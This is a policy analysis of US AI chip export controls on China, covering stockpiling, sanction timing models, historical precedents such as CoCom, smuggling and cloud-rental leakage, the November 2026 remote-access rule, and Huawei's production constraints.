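Huawei had a similar reserve of processors. It had obtained more than 2.9 million dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside chips, from TSMC in violation of export controls. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpiled foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025 and the TSMC dies by about the middle of 2026. They forecast that Chinese-made memory would then be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of the 910C chips in 2026, so on their account the stockpile delayed the effect of the controls by about a year but did not prevent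 it. Their forecast assumes no smuggling, and their research firm, SemiAnalysis, argues for stricter controls.

Stockpiling does more lasting damage to equipment sanctions than to memory sanctions, because a machine bought before the rules take effect keeps producing for years, while a stack of memory is used up in one chip. New US rules routinely exempt Japanese and Dutch suppliers, on the understanding that their own governments will impose matching rules. Those rules often come six months later or never, and Chinese firms use the gap to rush-order years' worth of machines. CXMT, China's main memory maker, bought years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected Washington to blacklist it, which had not happened as of September 2025.

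### Why fast growth shortens the lag

When a country's stock of chips is growing quickly, it has yet to acquire most of the chips it will have in two years, so a ban on new purchases soon creates a large shortage.

Suppose that a country's installed stock would grow by a factor *g* each year without a sanction. If the stock is S today, it would be S × g^t after *t* years. If all new supply stops today and the old chips keep running, the stock stays at S. The country then has a fraction S / (S × g^t), or g^(−t), of what it would have had. The missing share is

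1 − g^(−t),

which is also the share of the stock that the country would have bought in those *t* years.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. It estimates that the factor was roughly 6 in 2023. The table compares these two rates with an invented rate of 1.3 for a slow-growing industry.

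| Yearly growth factor | Missing after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Time until half is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 12% | 23% | 41% | 32 months |
| 2.5 | 37% | 60% | 84% | 9 months |
| 6 | 59% | 83% | 97% | 5 months |

The best answer to the claim that short timelines leave no time for sanctions is that, if computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, 84 percent of what would be running in January 2029 is not yet running in January 2027. The factories that will make those chips may already be fixed, as Manheim says, but who will buy the chips is still undecided.

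The calculation assumes steady growth and applies a worldwide figure for sales, 2.5, to a single country's stock. If sales grow steadily for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate, and Epoch AI did find that total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. China's rate could well be lower, which would lengthen the lag.

The formula also leaves out the retirement of old chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* suggests that this hardly matters, because the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. If some old chips wear out, the missing share is slightly larger. The same source notes that delivered chips may need more time to come online, so the count starts some months after a ban. Training a new model adds a further lag.

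The least realistic assumption is that no chips leak through. If the target still gets half of the chips it would have bought, every percentage in the table halves, and the shortage levels off below 50 percent however long the sanction lasts. At a growth factor of 2.5, a 50 percent shortage puts the target nine months behind. So a half-effective sanction can reach most of its full effect within two years and gain almost nothing after that.

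Fast growth also limits how long a stockpile lasts. If a company's stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the past year's purchases make up 60 percent of it. Stockpiling that many again would cover only the next six months of growth.

But once a sanction ends, its effect fades as the target's chip stock grows. Suppose a complete cut-off lasts one year, and the target then goes back to buying what it would have bought anyway. Its shortage is 60 percent on the day the ban ends, 24 percent a year later and about 10 percent a year after that. The shortage halves about every nine months because the chips the target missed become a smaller share of a growing total. The target's delay shrinks from 12 months to less than 4 in the first year after the ban. If sellers have enough chips to supply the returning customer, a chip sanction therefore sustains a lead in compute only while it is in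 force.

### What 174 earlier sanctions show about time

Sanctions have a reputation for working early or not at all. Much of the evidence comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, in which Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success.

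Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average, and failed ones 8.4. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that governments should impose sanctions quickly and at full strength. Tightening them step by step gives the target time to find other suppliers, build alliances and rally its population.

Hufbauer and colleagues caution that the averages don't prove that sanctions become less effective with age. A sanction that works usually ends because it has worked, while governments hate to admit failure and leave a useless one in place for decades. Targets with help from another major power held out for more than 13 years on average, compared with under six for those without it. In these cases, the long duration may be as much a result of the failure as a cause of it.

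The cases closest to chip sanctions are the 29 that aimed to weaken a country's military potential. Sanctions lasted an average of 6.2 years in the successes and 11.7 in the failures, but the difference comes mostly from a few very long cases, such as the sanctions on North Korea, which had lasted 56 years when the book appeared. The median duration in the book's list is four years for both successes and failures. The book therefore contains little evidence that time by itself decides the outcome of this type of sanction.

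A larger problem is how the scores define success. Most sanctions in the collection were meant to pressure a government into giving up a policy. A chip sanction meant to protect a lead only has to leave Chinese developers with less compute on the date that matters, even if Beijing doesn't change any policy.

The nuclear cases show that these two standards can give opposite verdicts on the same sanctions. India and Pakistan built the bomb despite sanctions, and in 2007 North Korea and Iran were still pursuing their programs, so Hufbauer and colleagues score the sanctions on all four as failures. Yet they also write that withholding key components "has no doubt added years" to each country's effort. A supporter of chip sanctions would be happy with a delay like that, because the sanctions would serve their purpose if AGI arrived during the added years.

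Hufbauer and colleagues' advice to act quickly applies to chip sanctions better than their success rates do, because a target can prepare for a denial of goods just as it can prepare for pressure. The United States instead tightened its chip rules in steps, in 2022, 2023 and 2024. But Hufbauer and colleagues also recognize that ambitious sanctions usually need allies, and that persuading them takes time. A government that waits for its allies gives the target notice, while one that acts alone leaves the allies' suppliers free to keep selling, as happened with Japanese and Dutch chipmaking machines.

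### Iran and the early peak

The economists Dizaji and van Bergeijk have tried to explain why so many successes come early. Their 2012 working paper, *Early phase success and long run failure of economic sanctions*, uses a version of the same collection, in which 55 percent of the successes since 1945 came within the first two years.

In their explanation, a country that trades freely specializes in some goods and imports the rest. When an embargo begins, it has too much of what it made for export and too little of what it imported. For a while it is worse off than a country that never traded. The loss shrinks, but doesn't vanish, as workers and capital move into industries that replace the imports. By then the country also has less to gain from giving in, because it would have to reorganize again to resume trading.

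They tested the idea on Iran with a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which each variable depends on the past values of all the others. Researchers can use it to estimate how a shock to one variable affects the rest. Using annual data from 1961 to 2008, they represented a boycott of Iranian oil as a fall in oil income per person. They then traced its effects through imports, government spending, investment and other economic variables to a score for how democratic or autocratic the government was. They ran 20 small versions of the model before building a larger one, because 48 years of data can't support many variables at once.

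*Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions* (Dizaji and van Bergeijk, 2013) reports that lost oil and gas income pushed Iran toward democracy, but that the effect was significant only in the first two years. After six to seven years, the effect turned negative as the economy adjusted.

This study is weak evidence for a general rule about timing. It covers one country, and its data end before the European and American oil boycott it is about, so it uses changes in oil income from other causes as a proxy. It also measures effects on democracy, while the boycott's stated purpose was to stop nuclear proliferation.

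The early peak probably doesn't apply to chips. An oil boycott cuts off income as soon as buyers stop paying, but a chip ban leaves every installed chip running, so its effect starts at zero and peaks years later. The adjustment that the model predicts does apply, as Chinese companies are moving people and money into the missing industries. The remaining uncertainty is how long that takes for something as difficult to make as an advanced chip.

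### CoCom, a computer embargo that lasted 45 years

The closest precedent is the embargo that the United States and its allies maintained against the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they founded in 1949. Computers became one of the embargo's most important targets. Like the chip sanctions, the embargo was an attempt to deny a rival a capability, and it had to keep up with a technology that improved quickly.

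Judged by the technology gap alone, the embargo's effect hardly faded. In 1987, almost four decades after the embargo began, the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* reported an expert panel's review of the intelligence. The panel found that the Soviet Union was about 5 to 10 years behind the West in most technology with both civilian and military uses, and was not closing the gap. A Cold War report in Time magazine put Soviet computers three to ten years behind, also with no sign of catching up.

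It is much harder to say how much of the lag CoCom caused. Between 1976 and 1980, Soviet agents met more than 3,500 specific requests from Soviet industry, and about 70 percent of the items were under Western export controls. The National Academies panel blamed much of the lag on the Soviet system, in which secrecy cut laboratories off from each other and factory managers avoided new methods for fear of missing their production quotas.

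Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes how a truck factory, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer. Hufbauer and colleagues agree that mismanagement harmed the Soviet economy far more than sanctions did, although they think CoCom slowed work on particular weapons. They score CoCom 6 out of 16, which counts as a failure.

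*Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) describes Soviet computing in the late 1950s as a real challenge to the West. Part of the later gap came from the Soviet leadership's decision in 1967 to import and copy Western computers, which forced researchers to abandon much of their original work. An industry that copies is always behind by at least the time it takes to copy. The decision came within months of Washington agreeing to license production lines for low-performance computers to Eastern Europe. Cappiello sees the two as connected, and concludes that the policies of both sides together widened the gap far more than anyone had expected.

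That history offers some support for selling China weaker American chips rather than forcing it to develop its own. But the Soviet leadership chose dependence to save money on research, whereas Beijing is spending heavily to avoid dependence. It may buy the weaker chips and still build up its own industry.

CoCom also had to keep changing what it withheld. *Computers and the Cold War* describes how in the 1970s the United States let Britain sell its slower computers to the East so that Britain would stay in CoCom, but strictly controlled faster ones. Chip sanctions need even more frequent revision. A ban that covers one generation of chips but exempts the next is worth little within a few years. Obsolescence also helps the sanctioning side, since a stockpile of 2024 chips becomes less useful every year.

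Several differences suggest that chip sanctions will fade faster than CoCom did. Galeev and Sastry note that China can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals, has recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC, and sells technology to the whole world, none of which the Soviet Union could do on a comparable scale. CoCom was also in place before transistors transformed electronics, whereas Washington is trying to assemble a coalition with the race already under way. Even with these advantages, CoCom constantly let technology through. Galeev and Sastry find only one case of evasion that led to a strong American response, the sale of Japanese and Norwegian machine-tool technology that helped make Soviet submarines quieter.

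Small-scale smuggling weakens the chip sanctions less than it weakened Cold War sanctions on computers. In 1983 a smuggling ring's attempt to get seven large computers to the Soviet Union was a major case, because even a few such machines were valuable for designing microelectronics. A leading AI developer needs hundreds of thousands of chips, so smuggling in a few hundred changes very little.

The National Academies panel thought that losing a few units of most products rarely mattered, but it made an exception for machines that produce other hardware, such as the precision ball-bearing grinders that the Soviet Union had once bought legally. Lithography machines fit this exception. Each one that gets through can make chips for years, so a sanction on equipment can tolerate far fewer leaks than a sanction on chips.

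## How many chips still reach China: smuggling, rented computing and licensed sales

A ban on chips can work even if some get through, and one extra term in the stock formula shows how well. Let *q* be the share of its would-be purchases that the target still obtains, by any route. After *t* years the target has its old chips plus a fraction *q* of those it would have added. As a share of the stock it would have had without the sanction, that is

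g^(−t) + q(1 − g^(−t)).

If compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and 30 percent of purchases still get through, after one year the target has 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 58 percent, of the stock it would have had without restrictions. After two years it has 41 percent. The delay is the time that unrestricted growth would take to close the gap, which is −ln(share) / ln(g) years, where g is the annual growth factor. The delay is 7 months after one year and 12 months after two.

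But the delay has a ceiling. As the old chips become a negligible part of the total, the share approaches *q* and the delay approaches −ln(q) / ln(g), which is about 16 months when 30 percent leaks through.

| Share that still arrives | Delay after 1 year | Delay after 2 years | Ceiling on the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 months | 24 months | None |
| 10% | 10 months | 18 months | 30 months |
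| 30% | 7 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 50% | 5 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| 70% | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months |

Leaks therefore matter more the later AGI arrives. Cutting them from 30 percent to 10 percent adds only three months of delay in the first year but nearly doubles the maximum delay.

The formula keeps *q* constant, so the leak has to grow as fast as the market, by a factor of 2.5 a year. If smugglers brought in the same amount of compute every year, they would supply a shrinking share of the market.

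### Smuggling

The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute at the time. Epoch AI looked at both the diversion of chips from legitimate sellers and their sale to buyers in China, since every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

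On the export side, the researchers added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists reported as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025 and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of this total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had about 50,000 fewer Nvidia chips in its data centers than it had imported. The researchers reduced the total for allegations that may be wrong and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it for undetected smuggling. Their median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

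The estimate from the Chinese side multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). With an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, the median is about 700,000 chips.

The two medians are close, but both ranges are so wide that they would overlap almost regardless of the true number. The least certain input is the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of the smuggling has been detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

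Earlier estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its range for dealers' sales from the same work.

Customs records provide a more independent check on the estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes its September 2026 finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce this pattern, because the exporter has a reason to hide the destination, while selling the chips inside China breaks no Chinese law. At the price per unit of compute in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about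 180,000 H100-equivalents. But two countries' trade figures seldom match exactly, and goods that pass through a third port can create a gap without any smuggling, so the records support the estimate without narrowing it much.

By Epoch AI's count, smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, growing a little faster than the world market. The number of smuggled chips grew only about 1.7-fold, but smugglers had switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which have far more computing power. Smugglers benefit from better chips just as lawful buyers do, which makes a constant or even rising *q* easier to believe.

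### Renting abroad

Rented chips supply about as much of China's compute as smuggled ones. An October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, attributes 24 percent of China's AI computing power to remote access and about 22 percent to smuggling, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of the same research, says the total includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud computing. It gives that total as 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 1 million of them rented, with a forecast of 8.8 million for the end of 2027, 2.8 million of them rented.

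Rented computing is the hardest part to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, if they track it at all, so researchers have to infer it from the data centers. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses Epoch AI's records of sites whose tenants are probably Chinese. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the capacity in those records. One clue to the tenants is that DayOne, which runs the two largest sites, earns 69 percent of its revenue from an unnamed customer that owns a short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this customer to be ByteDance, the parent of TikTok.

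ChinaTalk puts the rented share at about a fifth, down from more than a third in its April estimate, which used an older model. But rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates the rented share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, when counting only compute that could train the most advanced models. Moonshot's flagship model, Kimi K3, reportedly depended on rented chips. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained it on servers in Thailand.

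Chinese companies switch between these routes. When Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance moved more of their training to Southeast Asia, according to Patria.cz's *Čínské firmy trénují modely AI v cizině*, which cites the Financial Times. The Financial Times also counted about $1 billion worth of banned chips entering China between April and July. Closing a route that supplies a quarter of China's compute would therefore reduce that compute by less than a quarter, unless the other routes were already full.

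### Licensed sales that hardly arrived

The H200 licenses authorized more computing power for China than all the smuggling through 2025 supplied. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Chinese companies sought 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. These were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100 (its advantage is in memory), so the approvals covered at least 879,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost a fifth of the Institute for Progress's total for China.

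Very few of the licensed chips arrived. By May, about ten companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received one. In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists orders from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November, and those orders were still marked "not shipped". Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

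American conditions explain some of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and applicants must list any remote users in China and seven other countries. But Beijing also restricted purchases. In August 2025 Chinese regulators told Alibaba and ByteDance to pause new orders for the H20, and later they ordered the largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips altogether. They have since effectively blocked imports of the H200 to push companies toward Chinese chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

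The approved sales could still bring chips into China later, because Beijing can lift its own limits at any time. The same article mentions a large number of H200s said to be in storage in Hong Kong, which China could let in if the shortage got worse. Unused licenses may also stay valid for some time. In 2023 the Commerce Department said that export licenses generally last four years and that companies leave a substantial number partly unused, according to Reuters' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2023).

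The market research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026 (The Standard, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, 2026), which fits badly with this account. US officials, however, called the number of H200s "trivial". IDC didn't specify the models or whether it had included smuggled chips, so adding its figure to an estimate of smuggling could count the same chips twice.

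### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for China's compute range from under 2 million to 4.6 million H100-equivalents. They differ mainly because they are for different dates and only some include rented chips.

| Source | Date | What it counts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Chips inside China | About 1.9 million |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | Chips inside China and rented abroad | 2.7 to 2.8 million |
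| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | Chips inside China and rented abroad | 4.6 million |

Epoch AI got its figure by adding its median estimate for smuggling to the roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents it thinks China imported legally or made. ChinaTalk's April estimate is larger mainly because more than a third of it is rented computing. Without the rented computing, it is about 1.8 million, close to Epoch AI's figure.

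Rented chips also explain why Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, while the Institute for Progress estimates 22 percent. Adding about 900,000 rented H100-equivalents to Epoch AI's total lowers the smuggled share to 24 percent.

A German investors' article, *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), attributes a much lower total, 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026, to the Institute for Progress. The article doesn't define this figure, but it can't be the same quantity as the 4.6 million.

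As a cross-check, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the compute that China's AI services and training runs need, and got the equivalent of about 2.8 million chips. This almost exactly matches the April chip count, but the author had seen that count the day before and calls the method partly guesswork.

A count of chips doesn't measure their total computing power. CSIS projects 4.6 million AI chips, most of them weakened models, and its match with the Institute for Progress's number is a coincidence. Epoch AI estimates that almost $18 billion worth of one weakened model, the H20, amounts to just 220,000 H100-equivalents.

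Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast by IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur that China's AI computing power will reach 2,576.5 exaflops (billions of billions of calculations a second) in 2026. That equals about 2.6 million H100s if they count calculations on 16-bit numbers, or about 1.3 million if they count 8-bit ones. The growth rate is easier to compare with other forecasts. An 87.9 percent increase is a factor of 1.9 a year, the same as in the Institute for Progress's forecast for 2027. Both are below the factor of 2.5 for worldwide sales. One would expect this if the sanctions are working, but Beijing's own limits on imports would have the same effect.

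We can't calculate *q* from these totals, because nobody knows how much China would have bought without sanctions. According to Epoch AI's customs data, about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent is in the United States. If China would have taken 20 percent without sanctions, it is getting half of what it wanted and the ceiling on the delay is 9 months. If it would have taken 25 percent, the ceiling is 12 months. Counting compute rented abroad would lower both ceilings.

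### How Washington reopened the routes

A government can erode a sanction by relaxing its own rules, and it can do so faster than smugglers can. The administration restricted H20 sales in April 2025 and promised licenses about three months later. By the time Nvidia received approval in August, Beijing was telling companies not to buy the chips. While the restriction lasted, it mostly raised demand for smuggled chips, and Epoch AI notes that this demand seemed to fall when the restriction ended.

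Shelving the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 had a longer-lasting effect. The rule would have required licenses for chip exports to the countries where Chinese companies were renting computing power. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the interim replacement was mainly a warning that training models for Chinese companies could support weapons programs or military intelligence. Commercial renting continued, and from January to October 2026 alone, the sites in Malaysia and Indonesia that ChinaTalk connects with Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

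The decision also allowed chip shipments to Chinese companies' branches abroad. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department closed this gap a year later with new guidance. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the department let legitimate data centers keep using the chips they already had. A gap in the rules therefore still has effects after it closes, because chips bought while it was open keep running.

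By approving H200 sales to China, Washington loosened a restriction that had been in force for years. The Institute for Progress, which opposed the sales, calculated that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. If Beijing had allowed the purchases, Washington's decision alone could have given China more compute than two years of smuggling.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 moves in the opposite direction by requiring a license when a data center anywhere outside the United States gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The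 National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that data centers that share workloads count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster between buildings.

Companies that already rent out more than this have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license or drop their Chinese customers. The rule works much faster than a ban on sales because it can take away computing power that Chinese developers are using today.

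The rule exempts chips that a data center uses exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that users see. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also builds advanced AI models. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told ChinaTalk that a broad reading of this exemption would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects the government to deal with that.

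Enforcement requires finding out who uses chips in buildings that the United States doesn't control. Suppliers must ask whether a data center's customers are Chinese-owned and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a supplier who is aware of a high probability of Chinese use already counts as knowing about it.

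Officials also have to check the answers, and in 2025 the United States had eight export-control officers abroad, only one of them in Southeast Asia. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026, and could have 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress funds them. More visits won't be enough on their own, because companies can deceive inspectors. An indictment described by Mint alleges that in December 2025 a company showed an officer dummy servers in a Southeast Asian warehouse, after moving the stickers onto them from the real ones.

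The rule had some effects within days. The Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai company that provides infrastructure for Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal. Nvidia asked its partners to stop delivering servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report cited in *KI-Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026). A cloud provider told the newspaper that nobody knew how to apply for the license, even though the 90 days had begun. Tencent's president said its model training would slow down.

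In the Institute for Progress's forecast, China would go from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in about a year without the rule. If the rule stopped all renting and nothing replaced it, China would have 6 million at the end of 2027, roughly seven months later than it would otherwise have reached that amount. Stopping half the renting would delay China by roughly three months. In ChinaTalk's model, which covers only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, every 10 percent of rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. At that rate, the rule would have to stop somewhat more than half of rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title.

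The main threat to these numbers is that Chinese users may replace the computing they lose. Some people in the industry expect small operators with only Chinese customers to drop out of sight and smuggle their chips into China. Others expect middlemen to rent out capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan.

### The chance that a sanction lasts two or five years

Seven American measures have a long enough record to count.

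| Measure | Began | What happened | Time before Washington loosened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on advanced chips | October 2022 | H200 became eligible for licenses | 3.2 years |
| Chipmaking equipment controls | October 2022 | Still in force | 4.2 years so far |
| Tighter chip limits | October 2023 | H200 became eligible for licenses | 2.2 years |
| High-bandwidth memory controls | December 2024 | Still in force | 2 years so far |
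| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Shelved before companies had to comply | 4 months |
| H20 license requirement | April 2025 | Administration promised licenses | 3 months |
| Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended for a year | 6 weeks |

Four of the seven measures lasted two years without being loosened. None was imposed early enough to have lasted five. A simple way to estimate longer survival is to assume that every measure faces the same risk of being loosened each year. Together, the seven went about 12.3 years without being loosened, and Washington loosened five of them, a rate of about 0.41 a year. The chance that a measure lasts *t* years is then e^(−0.41t), or about 44 percent for two years and 13 percent for five. If only the three measures that Washington dropped or suspended entirely count as loosened, the chances rise to about 65 percent for two years and 35 percent for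 five.

Seven cases is a very small sample, and the risk clearly differs among them. The three measures that ended within months all date from 2025, when the administration was bargaining with Beijing over trade. The equipment controls have survived the same bargaining. The lower figures probably apply to a new sanction on finished or rented chips, and the higher figures to a new sanction on equipment. Any sanction that begins now and lasts five years must also survive the change of president in January 2029.

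The remote-access rule is also legally vulnerable. Fedasiuk says the Commerce Department considered such a measure in the mid-2000s, until its lawyers concluded that it lacked the authority. More recently, WilmerHale notes, BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to grant that authority, apparently because it assumed it needed the bill. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered renting, an argument that National Law Review mocks. A data center operator that lost its customers would have good arguments for a lawsuit. The bill would settle the question, and the House has passed it again, but an earlier version stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

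The administration is also divided. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. A week later President Trump helped Jensen Huang, who opposes the controls, return as head of Nvidia after a scandal over an alleged Chinese agent and chip smuggling. Even without being repealed, the rule could lose most of its effect if the Commerce Department grants licenses freely or reads the exemption broadly.

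## How fast China can replace foreign chips or manage with fewer

Smuggled, rented and licensed chips all come from foreign suppliers, so Washington can try to block them. It has much less control over what Chinese companies make or how well Chinese developers use the chips they have. Huawei's output is the best guide to Chinese production, because Epoch AI estimates that it accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power that China makes.

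### What holds Huawei back

Memory currently limits how many good AI chips Huawei can finish. Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is two generations behind the best, and CXMT, the main Chinese producer, has only begun to make it in quantity. Huawei designed its 2026 flagship chip, the Ascend 950, around this shortage. One version, the 950PR, probably uses slower memory that CXMT already makes in bulk. Huawei intends it for processing the user's prompt, when the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is designed for generating the answer, when the chip has to reread the model's internal numbers for each word.

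The processors themselves come from SMIC, which has no EUV machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors, the switches that do the calculating, on a square millimeter. The TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Both manufacturers will improve, but Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold density advantage through 2030.

SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory prints many chips at once. The share that work is called the yield, and it falls steeply as chips get larger. Suppose defects land at random, with D of them per square millimeter. A chip of area A then works with probability

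e^(−D × A).

If 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimeter smartphone chips work, the same defect density would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter chips working. This probably explains why Huawei built the Ascend 950 from two pieces of about 400 square millimeters, whereas the older 910C had two of about 665. At that defect density, the change would raise the yield of each piece from 18 to 35 percent, but it leaves less silicon for computation. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that CNAS estimated in September 2026 that SMIC's yield on this class of chip was 26 percent and TSMC's was 90 percent. At those yields, TSMC gets about 3.5 times as many working chips per wafer as SMIC does for chips of the same size.

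Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and about a seventh as much as Nvidia's newer B300. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, mostly by packing more silicon into each chip. Even so, no Ascend should come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024 until the 970, which is due in late 2028.

Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Software is probably the easiest of these weaknesses to fix, because fixing it requires no foreign machines. As Chinese developers use Ascend chips more, they find more faults that Huawei can then fix.

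### Less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output

Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei, by Venkat Somala, combines these limits into one comparison. Somala added up Huawei's sources of memory for 2026, worked out how many chips each source could supply, and converted the chips to H100-equivalents. The last column below applies Epoch AI's conversion to each row.

| Source of memory | Chip | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
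|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | About 380,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | About 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | About 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | About 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. The smuggling rows are the weakest part of the estimate. They rest on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative.

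For 2028, Epoch AI counted only chips with Chinese HBM. It used a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will start 100,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2028, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026. It assumed that Huawei's share of this memory falls from 75 to 65 percent as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and that a smaller producer, XMC, adds a tenth as much. On these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's nearly 100 million.

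The fall from 4 percent to 1 percent comes from leaving out other sources of memory, not from a decline in Chinese production. If only chips made with Chinese HBM are counted, Huawei's output rises from about half a percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1 percent in 2028. That output grows about eightfold in two years, faster than the worldwide rate of 2.5 times a year. The 1 percent is probably too low for Huawei's total output, since Huawei could keep using slower memory and smuggled HBM.

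Epoch AI splits the gap in output into two factors, how much more usable HBM Nvidia has and how much more computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

- 2026: 73 times the memory × 2.7 times the computing power per gigabyte ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 times the memory × 9 times the computing power per gigabyte ≈ 100

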